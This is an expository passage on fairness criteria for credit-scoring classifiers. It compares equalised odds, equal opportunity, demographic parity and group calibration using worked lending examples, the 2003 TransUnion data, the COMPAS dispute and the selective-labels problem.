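The first step is to find which combinations of FPR and TPR the lender can achieve in each group. In Group A, the classifier's FPR and TPR are (0.40, 0.90). The lender could also refuse everyone, which gives (0, 0), approve everyone, which gives (1, 1), or reverse every decision, which gives (0.60, 0.10). By choosing at random among these four policies for each applicant, it can reach any point inside the quadrilateral with these four corners. The corners for Group B are (0, 0), (0.35, 0.80), (0.65, 0.20) and (1, 1).

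Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie where the two shapes overlap. The lender looks for the cheapest point in the overlap by choosing four probabilities. Let a₁ be the chance of a loan for someone in Group A whom the classifier approves, and a₀ the chance for someone it refuses. Let b₁ and b₀ be the same for Group B. The lender minimises the total cost of its mistakes, subject to

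0.90a₁ + 0.10a₀ = 0.80b₁ + 0.20b₀ (equal TPRs)

0.40a₁ + 0.60a₀ = 0.35b₁ + 0.65b₀ (equal FPRs)

with each probability between 0 and 1. This is a linear programme, meaning that the cost and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns, and standard software solves it easily.

If a bad loan costs 4.6 times as much as refusing a repayer, the solution is a₁ = 0.89, a₀ = 0, b₁ = 1 and b₀ = 0.01. The lender refuses a random 11% of the people it would have approved in Group A and approves a random 1% of those it would have refused in Group B. Both groups then have a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.36. About 93 people in Group A lose a loan, including 88 who would have repaid it, and three people in Group B gain one.

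A lender that has scores can do better, because each cutoff gives it another pair of true and false positive rates. These pairs form each group's ROC curve, and the lender can reach the area beneath it by choosing randomly between cutoffs. Only pairs under both curves are available to both groups, so at each false positive rate, the group with the lower curve limits the true positive rate for everyone.

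In the running example, the cheapest shared point is Group B's present position, (0.35, 0.80), where the lender approves 35% of defaulters and 80% of repayers. If straight lines join the points for the three cutoffs considered earlier, the cutoff that approves 80% of Group A's repayers approves only 30% of its defaulters. No single cutoff puts Group A at the shared point, so the lender has to use two, approving everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and deciding at random in between.

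When scores are fine-grained, a lender can satisfy equal opportunity without randomising decisions, because it only has to find cutoffs that give the groups the same true positive rate (TPR). In this table, Group A's figure comes first in each pair.

| | Present cutoff | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.35 |
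| Repayers refused | 90, 160 | 180, 160 | 180, 160 |
| Defaulters approved | 40, 70 | 30, 70 | 35, 70 |
| Cost to the lender, in refused repayers | 751 | 796 | 818 |

Hardt and colleagues prove that correcting the best possible score in this way produces the best possible classifier that satisfies equalised odds. Correcting a score close to the best produces a classifier close to that one. If no mistake has a loss greater than 1, the extra loss per applicant is at most 2√2 times the largest difference between the two scores' TPRs or FPRs at any cutoff in any group. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) adds that building the constraint into training, with all the inputs available, never gives worse results than correcting the classifier afterwards, and generally gives better ones.

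### Five lending rules on credit scores from 2003

Hardt and colleagues applied these ideas to a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, produced by the credit-reporting agency TransUnion and covering four racial groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white. They imagined a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of avoiding default, and calculated its most profitable policy under each of five rules.

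| Rule | How the lender decides | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | A cutoff for each group at the score where 82% of its members don't default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cutoff, at the score where 82% of people overall don't default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Cutoffs that approve the same share of repayers in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two cutoffs for each group, with random decisions between them, so that TPRs and FPRs are equal | 80.2% |
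| Demographic parity | Cutoffs that approve the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, Black repayers had a much lower chance of qualifying than other repayers. Under demographic parity, they had a higher chance. Equal opportunity reduced the lender's profit by 7.2% from the maximum, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity.

Equalised odds cost the lender 19.8%, mainly because the scores predicted default more accurately for white people than for the other groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender could use that accuracy to refuse more white defaulters, but equalised odds required it to treat every group like the one that was hardest to predict. The lender also lent more cautiously under equalised odds, so repayers in all four groups found it slightly harder to get a loan.

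Part of this ranking was inevitable. No rule can earn more than the profit-maximising one, and equalised odds can't earn more than equal opportunity, because any policy that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies equal opportunity. The empirical findings are the size of the differences and where demographic parity ranks, and both depend on the data and on the hypothetical lender.

### What the 2003 data can show

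The profit figures are illustrations, reported without margins of error, and don't estimate what a real lender would lose. Hardt and colleagues counted defaults on any account, instead of the much rarer defaults on a new loan, because the higher default rate made the difference between equalised odds and equal opportunity clearer. They also kept the existing score and changed only the cutoffs, so a lender that could build a new model might lose less.

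The sample also has limits, according to the source of the data, the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). About a fifth of the 301,536 people whose credit records the Federal Reserve obtained had no score. Black people, younger people and residents of poorer areas were less likely to have one, so the study can't show how the five rules would affect many of the people lenders know least about. TransUnion designed the score to assess risk on existing accounts, and the sample represents people with credit records, who differ from loan applicants.

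The Federal Reserve tracked repayment for 18 months. It classed people as good or bad payers and left out those in between, such as someone who had been 60 days late but no worse. Of the 232,467 people with both of the scores it studied, 200,437 had a clear outcome. Information on race came mostly from Social Security card applications, which before 1981 offered only "White", "Black" and "Other". The Federal Reserve used a statistical model to estimate which of the earlier applicants were Hispanic, Asian or Native American, so comparisons involving Hispanic and Asian people are less certain than those between Black and white people. It warned that results from 2003 and 2004 might not hold in other periods.

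Newer data suggest that creditworthy people in some groups still receive lower scores. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca et al., 2026) links credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people, and finds gaps in scores between groups even after controlling for later delinquency. An earlier version of the study, described in *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026), compared 25-year-olds with spotless records both before and after they received their score. Black people in this group scored more than 30 points lower than white people on average, and Hispanic people 13 points lower. These are differences in average scores, so they don't show how large the TPR gap would be at a particular lender's cutoff. Bakker and colleagues also found that Black people fell behind more often than white people with the same score, which complicates any claim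 that the scores are simply biased against them.

### Two explanations with the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues proved a limit on their own criterion, equalised odds. They call a test "oblivious" if it uses only outcomes, group membership and scores or decisions. Equalised odds, demographic parity and calibration by group are all oblivious. They describe two hypothetical scenarios in which a score differs between groups for very different reasons, and prove that no oblivious test can distinguish the two scenarios.

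In the first scenario, the lender has two inputs. One reveals only the applicant's group, like home language in the earlier example. The other, such as past financial activity, is related to group membership only through repayment. Because repayment rates differ between the groups, the most accurate score uses both inputs and lowers an applicant's score for belonging to the group that repays less often.

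In the second world, the lender's only input is wealth, which differs between the groups. A person's chance of repaying depends only on wealth, so the most accurate score is wealth itself.

The worlds can be made to match exactly. For this proof only, code the two groups as a = 1 and a = −1, repayment as y = 1 and default as y = −1. The groups are equal in size. In the first world,

P(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay)),

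so 88% of one group repays and 12% of the other. Financial activity, F, equals y plus random noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Combining the two inputs with Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 | A = a, F) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(a + F))).

The chance of repayment depends only on the sum a + F, so that sum is the best score. In the second world, wealth, W, has the same distribution within each group as a + F has in the first world, and the chance of repayment is 1 / (1 + exp(−2W)). Each combination of group, score and outcome is then as common in one world as in the other, so every oblivious test gives the same result in both.

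In both worlds, the score violates equalised odds and the lender can fix it by subtracting a. In the first world, this removes home language and leaves financial activity. In the second, it subtracts a point from everyone in the richer group and adds a point for everyone in the poorer one. If one person from each group has W = 0, both have a 50% chance of repaying, but with a cutoff of zero on the corrected score, the lender would approve the person from the poorer group and refuse the other. Many people would welcome the first correction and object to the second.

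An auditor with access to the inputs still couldn't tell which explanation was right without knowing what the inputs meant. In this construction, W is always the sum of the other two inputs, so the same data fits both explanations.

The proof is no reason to prefer another measure, because it applies equally to approval rates and calibration. Hardt and colleagues conclude that neither satisfying nor violating equalised odds proves whether a lender is fair, but they see a violation as a reason to investigate.

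### Random decisions and separate cutoffs

Making error rates exactly equal across groups can require a lender to treat identical applicants differently at random. *Attainability and Optimality* proves that a deterministic classifier can satisfy equalised odds only under rather restrictive conditions, while a randomised one can nearly always do so and still be useful.

*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) shows what this would mean for borrowers in the 2003 data, scored from 0 to 100. Under one correction, white applicants scoring 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, though those scoring 25 were 6.6 times as likely to default. Someone scoring 24.5 had no chance, though they were only 1.03 times as likely to default as someone scoring 25. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant between the cutoffs could get.

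Small and colleagues propose making the chance of approval rise smoothly between the two cutoffs, and they report that this keeps the groups' error rates equal and preserves accuracy. Approval odds no longer jump suddenly, and people with better scores get better odds, but chance still decides some applications. A lender could avoid randomness by accepting a small gap in error rates or by aiming for equal opportunity.

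Under either option, a lender that corrects its decisions after training still needs a separate cutoff for each group. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that this correction is relatively easy to add because the lender can keep its existing scorecard. But the lender has to know each applicant's group when it decides, and American law largely forbids it to use that information. Two people with the same score can also get different decisions because of their race or sex. Hardt and colleagues recommend their correction only when a lender can no longer improve its inputs and data.

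### Worse decisions for the better-predicted group

A lender can also satisfy equalised odds by making worse decisions in one group without helping the other. In the running example, switching from equal opportunity to equalised odds adds five bad loans in Group A and changes nothing in Group B. Those five borrowers end up with debts they can't repay, and the lender loses money. Equal opportunity has a similar problem here, because the lender closes the TPR gap by refusing 90 more repayers in Group A.

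Hardt and colleagues can reply that these losses give the lender a reason to predict repayment in Group B more accurately, and that once it does, the gap closes without such losses. That may be a good reason for the lender, but it does little to help a repayer in Group A whom the lender refuses in the meantime. The reply also depends on the lender being able to get better information, and the evidence from credit reports suggests that some of that information doesn't exist yet.

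This objection is much weaker if equalised odds is used only as a measurement. An auditor who finds TPRs of 0.90 and 0.80 can ask the lender to look for better data on Group B without ordering it to refuse anyone in Group A. But the lender may do nothing, so a regulator that relies on measurement alone gives up some of the pressure on lenders that makes the criterion attractive.

### Relying on the repayment record

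Equalised odds uses recorded outcomes to divide people into repayers and defaulters, so the comparison is only as reliable as those records. Suppose 80 of Group B's 200 defaulters would have repaid if they had paid the same interest rate as Group A. Equalised odds would still count them as defaulters and treat refusing them as correct. Hardt and colleagues accept that labels can be unreliable or biased, and tell users to examine them with knowledge of the field.

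They also point out that all supervised learning needs the same kind of record, because it trains models on past outcomes. Someone who distrusts the repayment label therefore has reason to distrust the classifier as well as the fairness measure. Even so, if the same faulty label is used to train the classifier and to check it, the check can miss the fault.

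## The case for calibrated scores and a single cutoff

Some researchers think a lender should estimate each applicant's chance of repaying as accurately as it can, make sure a given score corresponds to the same chance in every group, and approve everyone above a single cutoff. Any gaps in approval or error rates then depend on how scores are distributed within each group. These researchers reject both demographic parity and equalised odds as goals. The main statement of this view is Corbett-Davies and Goel's *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), which Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) expanded into a journal article with the same title.

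### Scores that mean the same in every group

A score S is calibrated by group if

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every group a and every score s.

Among applicants who score 0.95, for example, 95% repay in both Group A and Group B. A score on a scale of 300 to 850 isn't a probability, so the usual test is whether people with the same score repay at the same rate in every group. An analyst can plot repayment rates against scores for each group, or run a regression that predicts repayment from the score and the group. If the coefficient on the group is close to zero, the score is roughly calibrated.

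A model that leaves out the protected attribute may fail this test. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a medical example. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a model that uses only those two inputs underestimates Asian Americans' risk. A clinic that used it to screen everyone with an estimated risk of at least 1.5% would in effect screen white patients at an actual risk of 1% and Asian patients at 3%. Adding race to the model would fix this. An American lender with the same problem would have to find other inputs, because Regulation B bars the use of race and sex in credit scoring systems.

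### Why one cutoff

A lender's break-even chance of repayment depends only on what it earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default, so it is the same for every group. If the lender refuses people in Group B with an 85% chance of repaying but approves people in Group A with a 75% chance, it loses money and holds Group B to a stricter standard. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. Gary Becker introduced the idea in a 1957 book and applied it to people who act out of ignorance as well as prejudice.

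Corbett-Davies and Goel extend the argument to borrowers, who benefit from a loan but suffer if they default. Wider effects, such as a foreclosure that lowers the value of nearby homes, fall mostly on the borrower's own community. If these costs and benefits are about the same for everyone, the cutoff that is best for society as a whole is also best for each group. That cutoff may not be the most profitable one for the bank, as in the earlier example of applicants with a 75% chance of repaying.

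Costs and benefits are not always the same for everyone. Mitchell and colleagues point out that being refused a loan for education may affect a person's life very differently from being refused a similar loan for a holiday home. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal costs can justify different cutoffs, and that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. This leaves room for the argument from unequal wealth, but they would want its supporters to choose cutoffs by their likely effects on people's lives. They see no reason why those cutoffs should produce equal approval rates or error rates.

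### A calibrated score with large gaps

Suppose every applicant scores either 0.95 or 0.45, and applicants with each score repay at exactly that rate in both groups. Group A has 900 high scorers and 100 low scorers, while Group B has 700 and 300. The base rates are again 0.90 and 0.80. A lender that breaks even at an 82% repayment rate approves the high scorers and refuses the low scorers.

| | Group A | Group B |
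|---|---|---|
| High scorers who repay | 855 | 665 |
| High scorers who default | 45 | 35 |
| Low scorers who would repay | 45 | 135 |
| Low scorers who would default | 55 | 165 |
| **Approval rate** | 900 / 1,000 = 0.90 | 700 / 1,000 = 0.70 |
| **True positive rate** | 855 / 900 = 0.95 | 665 / 800 = 0.83 |
| **False positive rate** | 45 / 100 = 0.45 | 35 / 200 = 0.175 |

The demographic parity difference is 0.20, twice that of a perfect classifier. The equalised odds difference is 0.275, which comes from the gap among defaulters. Yet the score is calibrated by group, and the lender makes the same decision about everyone with the same chance of repaying.

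The approval gap is so large because the score separates people imperfectly. Moving one person from the low score to the high score raises a group's expected number of repayers by only 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. A base-rate gap of 0.10 therefore requires a gap of 0.20 in the share of high scorers. In general, for a calibrated score with two values and a cutoff between them,

approval gap = base-rate gap / (high score − low score).

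With scores of 1 and 0, the lender would have a perfect classifier, and the approval gap would equal the base-rate gap. By Yeom and Tschantz's definition, the lender in the example amplifies the disparity between the groups even if its repayment records are accurate. Nobody in Group B faces a stricter standard, as a supporter of the single cutoff would point out, but a better score could halve the gap.

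### Infra-marginal applicants

Marginal applicants have a chance of repaying that is at the cutoff, and a lender's treatment of them reveals its standard. People well above or below the cutoff are infra-marginal. Approval rates, TPRs and FPRs average over everyone, so they depend heavily on infra-marginal applicants and can differ between groups that face the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a gap in error rates often reveals more about the groups' risk distributions than about the quality of the lender's decisions.

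In the two-score example, defaulters in Group A are much more likely to get a loan than defaulters in Group B because most people in Group A have high scores. In Group A, 45 of the 100 defaulters have high scores, compared with 35 of the 200 in Group B.

The gaps can shrink even when the lender treats its existing applicants the same way. Suppose 200 more people from Group A apply, each with a 5% chance of repaying, and the lender refuses them all. Group A's approval rate falls from 0.90 to 0.75 and its FPR from 0.45 to 0.16. The demographic parity difference drops from 0.20 to 0.05 and the equalised odds difference from 0.275 to 0.11. A lender could produce this result by advertising to people it does not intend to approve.

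Unequal error rates also don't show that the lender predicts one group less well, which weakens Hardt and colleagues' argument that equalised odds rewards better prediction. The score in the example ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter 83% of the time in Group B and 75% in Group A, counting ties as half, yet repayers in Group B are less likely to get a loan. Corbett-Davies and Goel found something similar when they predicted violent reoffending in Broward County, Florida, from the data behind the COMPAS controversy. The area under the curve was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but the FPR was much higher for Black defendants.

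The same problem affects a comparison of default rates among approved borrowers, which supporters of demographic parity suggest as a safeguard. Suppose a lender applies one cutoff, an 82% chance of repaying, to both groups. Two thirds of Group A's borrowers have a 99% chance of repaying and the rest have an 85% chance, while in Group B the proportions are reversed. About 94% of borrowers repay in Group A and 90% in Group B, and these rates alone might suggest that the lender was stricter with Group A. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) proposes estimating each group's risk distribution and cutoff together, and reports that the simpler comparison gave misleading results in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) says that the joint method has seen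 limited use because it requires considerable statistical knowledge.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best policy for each individual satisfies neither demographic parity nor equal FPRs. "Almost every" means roughly that distributions drawn at random would have zero probability of being an exception. But the theorem concerns exact equality, which a tiny change in either group can break, so it doesn't show that the gaps will be large.

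### What it would cost to equalise the rates

The lender in the two-score example could meet either criterion by treating people with the same score differently. This table shows the cheapest way to meet each criterion when a bad loan costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid.

| | Single cutoff | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers refused in Group A | 0 | 200 | 66 |
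| Low scorers approved in Group B | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Approval rate, A and B | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Cost to the lender, in refused repayers | 544 | 689 | 773 |

Between them, the two criteria here harm people in both groups. Under demographic parity, 200 people with a 95% chance of repaying lose their loans, and nobody in Group B gains one. Under equalised odds, 88 people in Group B get loans that more than half of them won't repay. With the credit-score changes that Liu and colleagues used, each of those 88 borrowers could expect to lose about 49 points.

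Corbett-Davies and colleagues use diabetes screening to make the same argument with real data. At a risk cutoff of 1.5%, a clinic would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of each group, it would have to raise the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans at low risk would have an unnecessary one. The example is persuasive partly because patients and clinics want the same thing. Lenders and applicants often don't, so moving the cutoff away from the lender's preference can help some applicants.

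Whether equalising error rates selects more or fewer people from a group also depends on which group has more people above the cutoff. In hospital data that Corbett-Davies and colleagues analysed, about 1,000 patients could join a care programme for people likely to have high medical costs. Choosing the patients most likely to have high costs would admit 205 Black patients, but equalising false negative rates would admit 113, because high costs were more common among Black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, high costs were less common among Black patients, and equalising the rates would admit more Black patients. Lending resembles the second case when the disadvantaged group has the lower repayment rate. Equalising error rates could therefore bring that group more loans, though some would go to people likely to default.

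### Calibration and equal average scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that calibration by group conflicts with equal average scores across groups for repayers and for defaulters. When base rates differ, a calibrated score can meet both requirements only if it predicts every outcome perfectly.

The proof is short. Write p for a group's base rate, y for the average score of its repayers and x for the average score of its defaulters. In a calibrated score, the group's average score equals its base rate, so

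p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y).

With base rates of 0.90 and 0.80, this becomes x = 9(1 − y) in Group A and x = 4(1 − y) in Group B. If x and y are the same in both groups, 9(1 − y) must equal 4(1 − y), which is possible only when y = 1 and x = 0. Every repayer then scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0.

In the two-score example, repayers average 0.925 in Group A and 0.866 in Group B, and defaulters average 0.675 and 0.538. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score that nearly meets all three conditions must either be nearly perfect or apply to groups with nearly equal base rates.

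This helps explain how Bakker and colleagues could find both that Black people had lower scores than white people with the same later repayment record and that they fell behind more often than white people with the same score. A calibrated score will usually produce the first pattern when base rates differ. The second pattern means the scores weren't calibrated by race, and calibrating them would lower Black people's scores relative to white people's. Someone who sees the first pattern as unfair would therefore not want to fix it by calibrating the scores.

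### Precision and error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result about the precision of yes-or-no decisions. In lending, precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of approved applicants who repay.

Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. The lender approves N × p × (1 − FNR) repayers and N × (1 − p) × FPR defaulters. By the definition of precision, the ratio of approved defaulters to approved repayers is (1 − PPV) / PPV. So

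(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the two-score example, precision is 0.95 in both groups. The equation gives an FPR of 9 × (0.05 / 0.95) × 0.95 = 0.45 for Group A and 4 × (0.05 / 0.95) × 0.831 = 0.175 for Group B, as in the table. If two groups have the same precision and the same FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ because the first factor differs.

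An exception is a lender that makes no bad loans. Its precision is 1 and its FPR is zero in every group, and it could refuse the same share of repayers in each. Equal precision and equal error rates are therefore possible without perfect prediction. If refused applicants must also have the same repayment rate in every group, the classifier has to be either perfect or always wrong.

Chouldechova's result explained a dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool rated Black defendants who didn't reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who didn't. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool had equal precision for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates and equal precision, some difference in error rates was unavoidable.

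A lender can't tell from the theorems which condition to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the results mostly reveal conflicts between flawed criteria, but a supporter of equalised odds could accept the same mathematics and give up calibration.

### When equal error rates are still possible

Neither theorem rules out a calibrated score that produces equal TPRs and FPRs at a particular cutoff. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, a blog post, gives an example. In lending terms, two groups have 50 applicants each, and 40 would repay in the first group and 10 in the second. The lender approves every repayer and a fifth of the defaulters in both groups, or 42 people in the first and 18 in the second. It can score approved applicants 40/42 (0.95) in the first group and 10/18 (0.56) in the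 second, and score everyone else 0. These scores are calibrated by group, and any single cutoff between 0 and 0.56 produces a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups.

Calibration and equalised odds are therefore not always incompatible when base rates differ. But precision is very unequal in this example, and a lender that required an 82% chance of repayment would refuse everyone in the second group. As the post explains, the two groups' ROC curves also have to meet at the chosen error rates, which is unlikely in practice.

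Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, identifies a common situation in which equal rates are impossible. In this situation, the ratio of people from Group A to people from Group B rises with the score. In the two-score example, Group B outnumbers Group A three to one at the low score, but Group A outnumbers Group B at the high score. If such a score is also calibrated and higher scores mean higher repayment rates, then Group A has the higher approval rate, TPR and FPR at any cutoff that approves some people and refuses others. The blog post's scores don't follow this pattern, so the result doesn't apply to them.

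Camp also proves a minimum size for the gaps, expressed as ratios. With base rates of 0.90 and 0.80, either the share of repayers refused is at least 1.125 times as high in Group B, or the FPR is at least twice as high in Group A. In the two-score example, both ratios exceed these minimums, at 3.4 and 2.6 respectively. According to Camp, researchers have found the same pattern of scores among Black and white borrowers in loan data. Camp warns against using the theorem as an excuse to stop checking models for harm.

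### Ignoring useful information

A lender can discriminate with a calibrated score and a single cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants, who live mostly in ZIP codes with high default rates. If Black and white applicants in the same ZIP code default equally often, the bank can base its scores on the ZIP code alone. The scores will be calibrated, and the bank can use them to refuse nearly all Black applicants, including many who would qualify if it also considered income and credit history. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

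Suppose the lender in the two-score example ignores whatever separates high scorers from low scorers in Group B and gives all 1,000 people a score of 0.80. That score is calibrated, because 80% of them repay. But it is below the 82% cutoff, so the lender refuses everyone in Group B, including the 700 people with a 95% chance of repaying.

Supporters of the single cutoff reply that calibration is necessary but not sufficient, and that a lender should use all the relevant information it has. The lender in the example also gives up the profit on 700 good applicants. This reply addresses the case of a lender that throws away information, but it is less helpful when the lender never collected any. Better data costs money, and a regulator would have to decide how much a lender should spend to learn about a small group.

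The problem can also arise by accident. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained the diabetes model on inaccurate age and body mass data for Asian Americans, its predictions remained calibrated. But the errors pushed their estimated risks towards the average, and the share of Asian Americans above the screening cutoff rose from 81% to 97%.

An auditor who compares error rates would catch the lender that refuses everyone in Group B, since its TPR there is zero. But the gap in error rates can shrink when predictions get worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel took the COMPAS data and merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger groups, giving everyone in a merged group its average risk. This kept the scores calibrated while removing information. The FPR for Black defendants fell until it matched that of white defendants, but the area under the curve dropped from 0.76 to 0.57,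 barely better than chance. An auditor who checks calibration or error rates also needs to know how well the score predicts within each group, and which available information the lender left out.

### Checking scores against a disputed record

Calibration also depends on recorded outcomes. Suppose again that 80 of Group B's 200 defaulters would have repaid at Group A's interest rate. A score that averages 0.80 in Group B matches the recorded repayment rate, but testing it against the record can't show that the rate would have been 0.88 on equal terms.

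In the hospital data, a model that predicted medical costs without using race was well calibrated for both Black and white patients, but costs were a poor measure of who needed help. Among patients with the same predicted chance of high costs, Black patients were considerably more likely to have five or more chronic conditions, probably because they had worse access to care and so spent less on it.

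Supporters of the single cutoff reply that lenders should choose a better outcome to predict, because equalising error rates on the same record wouldn't solve the problem. They also think the problem is smaller in lending than in criminal justice, where an arrest is an unreliable sign of a crime. In 2018 Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote that in lending the recorded outcome "corresponds exactly to the event of interest". The 2023 version replaced "exactly" with "more closely".

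## Whether recorded repayment is a fair yardstick

The three views differ partly over how far to trust the repayment record, which is also the standard for calling a classifier perfect. Lenders decide who gets a loan, on what terms, and what counts as a default, so a gap between groups in recorded repayment may partly reflect those decisions and not just the applicants. How far the record departs from true creditworthiness (the "construct" in Yeom and Tschantz's terms) is partly an empirical question.

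### Refused applicants have no record

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, which is known as the selective labels problem. In the running example, the lender sees outcomes for the 850 people it approved in Group A and the 710 in Group B, but not for the 440 it refused.

Among approved applicants, 810 of 850 repay in Group A (0.953) and 640 of 710 in Group B (0.901). A perfect classifier tested only on these people would show a demographic parity difference of 0.05, half the true figure of 0.10. The difference is smaller because the lender's refusals raised the repayment rate by about ten percentage points in Group B but only five in Group A. Selection can also exaggerate a gap. If the lender had picked its Group B borrowers at random, about 80% of them would have repaid, and the recorded gap would have been 0.15.

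The problem is worse for TPR and FPR. If an auditor calculates them from approved applicants alone, both rates are 1 in each group because everyone in the sample got a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal opportunity difference is then always zero, so any lender would pass a test based on it.

The mistake is harder to spot when a lender tests a new policy on past borrowers. Suppose the lender in the example tests the highest of the three cutoffs described earlier on the 1,560 people who already have loans. Group A's figure comes first in each pair.

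| | All applicants | Past borrowers only |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.55, 0.33 | 0.65, 0.46 |
| TPR | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.67, 0.50 |
| FPR | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.14 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Equalised odds difference | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Both differences look smaller than they are, while the FPR gap looks twice as large.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, found a similar understatement using 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded only 44.9% of them, and nobody knew how the other applicants would have repaid, so the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults for everyone, based on patterns in the real data. They compared average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants. Tests on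 funded applicants alone understated the difference for every method they tried. The simulation shows that the error can arise with realistic applicants, but not how large it was at the bank.

Without repayment outcomes for the people it refused, a lender can still calculate default rates among borrowers, and approval rates if it counts everyone who applied. It can also check calibration, but only for scores at which it has made loans. It can't calculate true positive rates, false positive rates, error rates or base rates.

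### Filling in the missing outcomes

In the credit industry, reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. The crudest method counts them all as defaulters. In the running example, that would put the base rates at 0.81 and 0.64 and widen the gap between them to 0.17. It would also make the lender's TPR 1 in both groups, because under that assumption the lender refused no one who would have repaid.

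A better method, extrapolation, trains a model on borrowers and uses it to predict the chance of repayment for everyone else. The analyst can then estimate a group's TPR as

sum of the chances of repayment of its approved applicants / sum of the chances of repayment of all its applicants.

Coston and colleagues set out two assumptions behind this. The first is that applicants with the same recorded details are equally likely to repay whether or not they got a loan. It fails if a loan officer turned people down for a reason that isn't in the data. The second is that applicants of every kind have some chance of getting a loan, so that the training data include borrowers like them.

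The second assumption can fail badly. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender, which rejected 337,277 of them. It made no loans to the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660, or to another 23,097 without a usable score. A model would therefore have no comparable borrowers to learn from for more than half the applications. The first assumption is also doubtful, because the records for borrowers and rejected applicants don't match. For borrowers, the loan amount may reflect a reduction by LendingClub's credit department, while for rejected applicants it is the amount they requested.

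Other methods also rely on assumptions, though different ones. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes several. Reweighting gives more influence to borrowers who resemble the people the lender refused, but it works only if there are such borrowers. Parcelling treats refused applicants as riskier than borrowers with similar scores, by an amount the analyst has to choose. The Heckman model estimates the lender's decision and the borrower's repayment together, which allows for hidden reasons for refusal but relies on assumptions about how the unexplained variation is distributed.

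An error in these predictions can distort a fairness measure even if it is the same size in every group. Valdrighi and colleagues show that

estimated base-rate gap = true gap + (refusal rate in A × error in A) − (refusal rate in B × error in B),

where the error is the predicted repayment rate of refused applicants minus the true one. Suppose the predictions are 15 percentage points too optimistic in both groups. The lender refuses 15% of Group A and 29% of Group B, so the estimated base-rate gap is 0.10 + 0.0225 − 0.0435 = 0.079. The estimated TPR gap rises from 0.10 to 0.12. An equally optimistic model therefore makes the groups look more alike in repayment and the lender look less fair to repayers in Group B.

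*How Costly is Noise?* avoids some of this guesswork by using people's other debts. More than 90% of the American mortgage applicants in its data had at least one other loan product on their credit report. The study counts a refused applicant as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years. Among approved applicants, this measure was highly correlated with mortgage default. It is still a stand-in, because a refused applicant never had to make the mortgage payments that might have caused them to default.

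Only a lender that has approved people at random can test these methods properly. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applicants this way, and Kozodoi and colleagues used the results. Of these applicants, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo had approved in the usual way. Monedo's rejections can't explain the whole difference. It approved 39,579 people and rejected 18,047, so even if everyone it rejected had defaulted, the overall rate would have been 58%. The random sample must also have differed in some other way, perhaps because it came from a different period.

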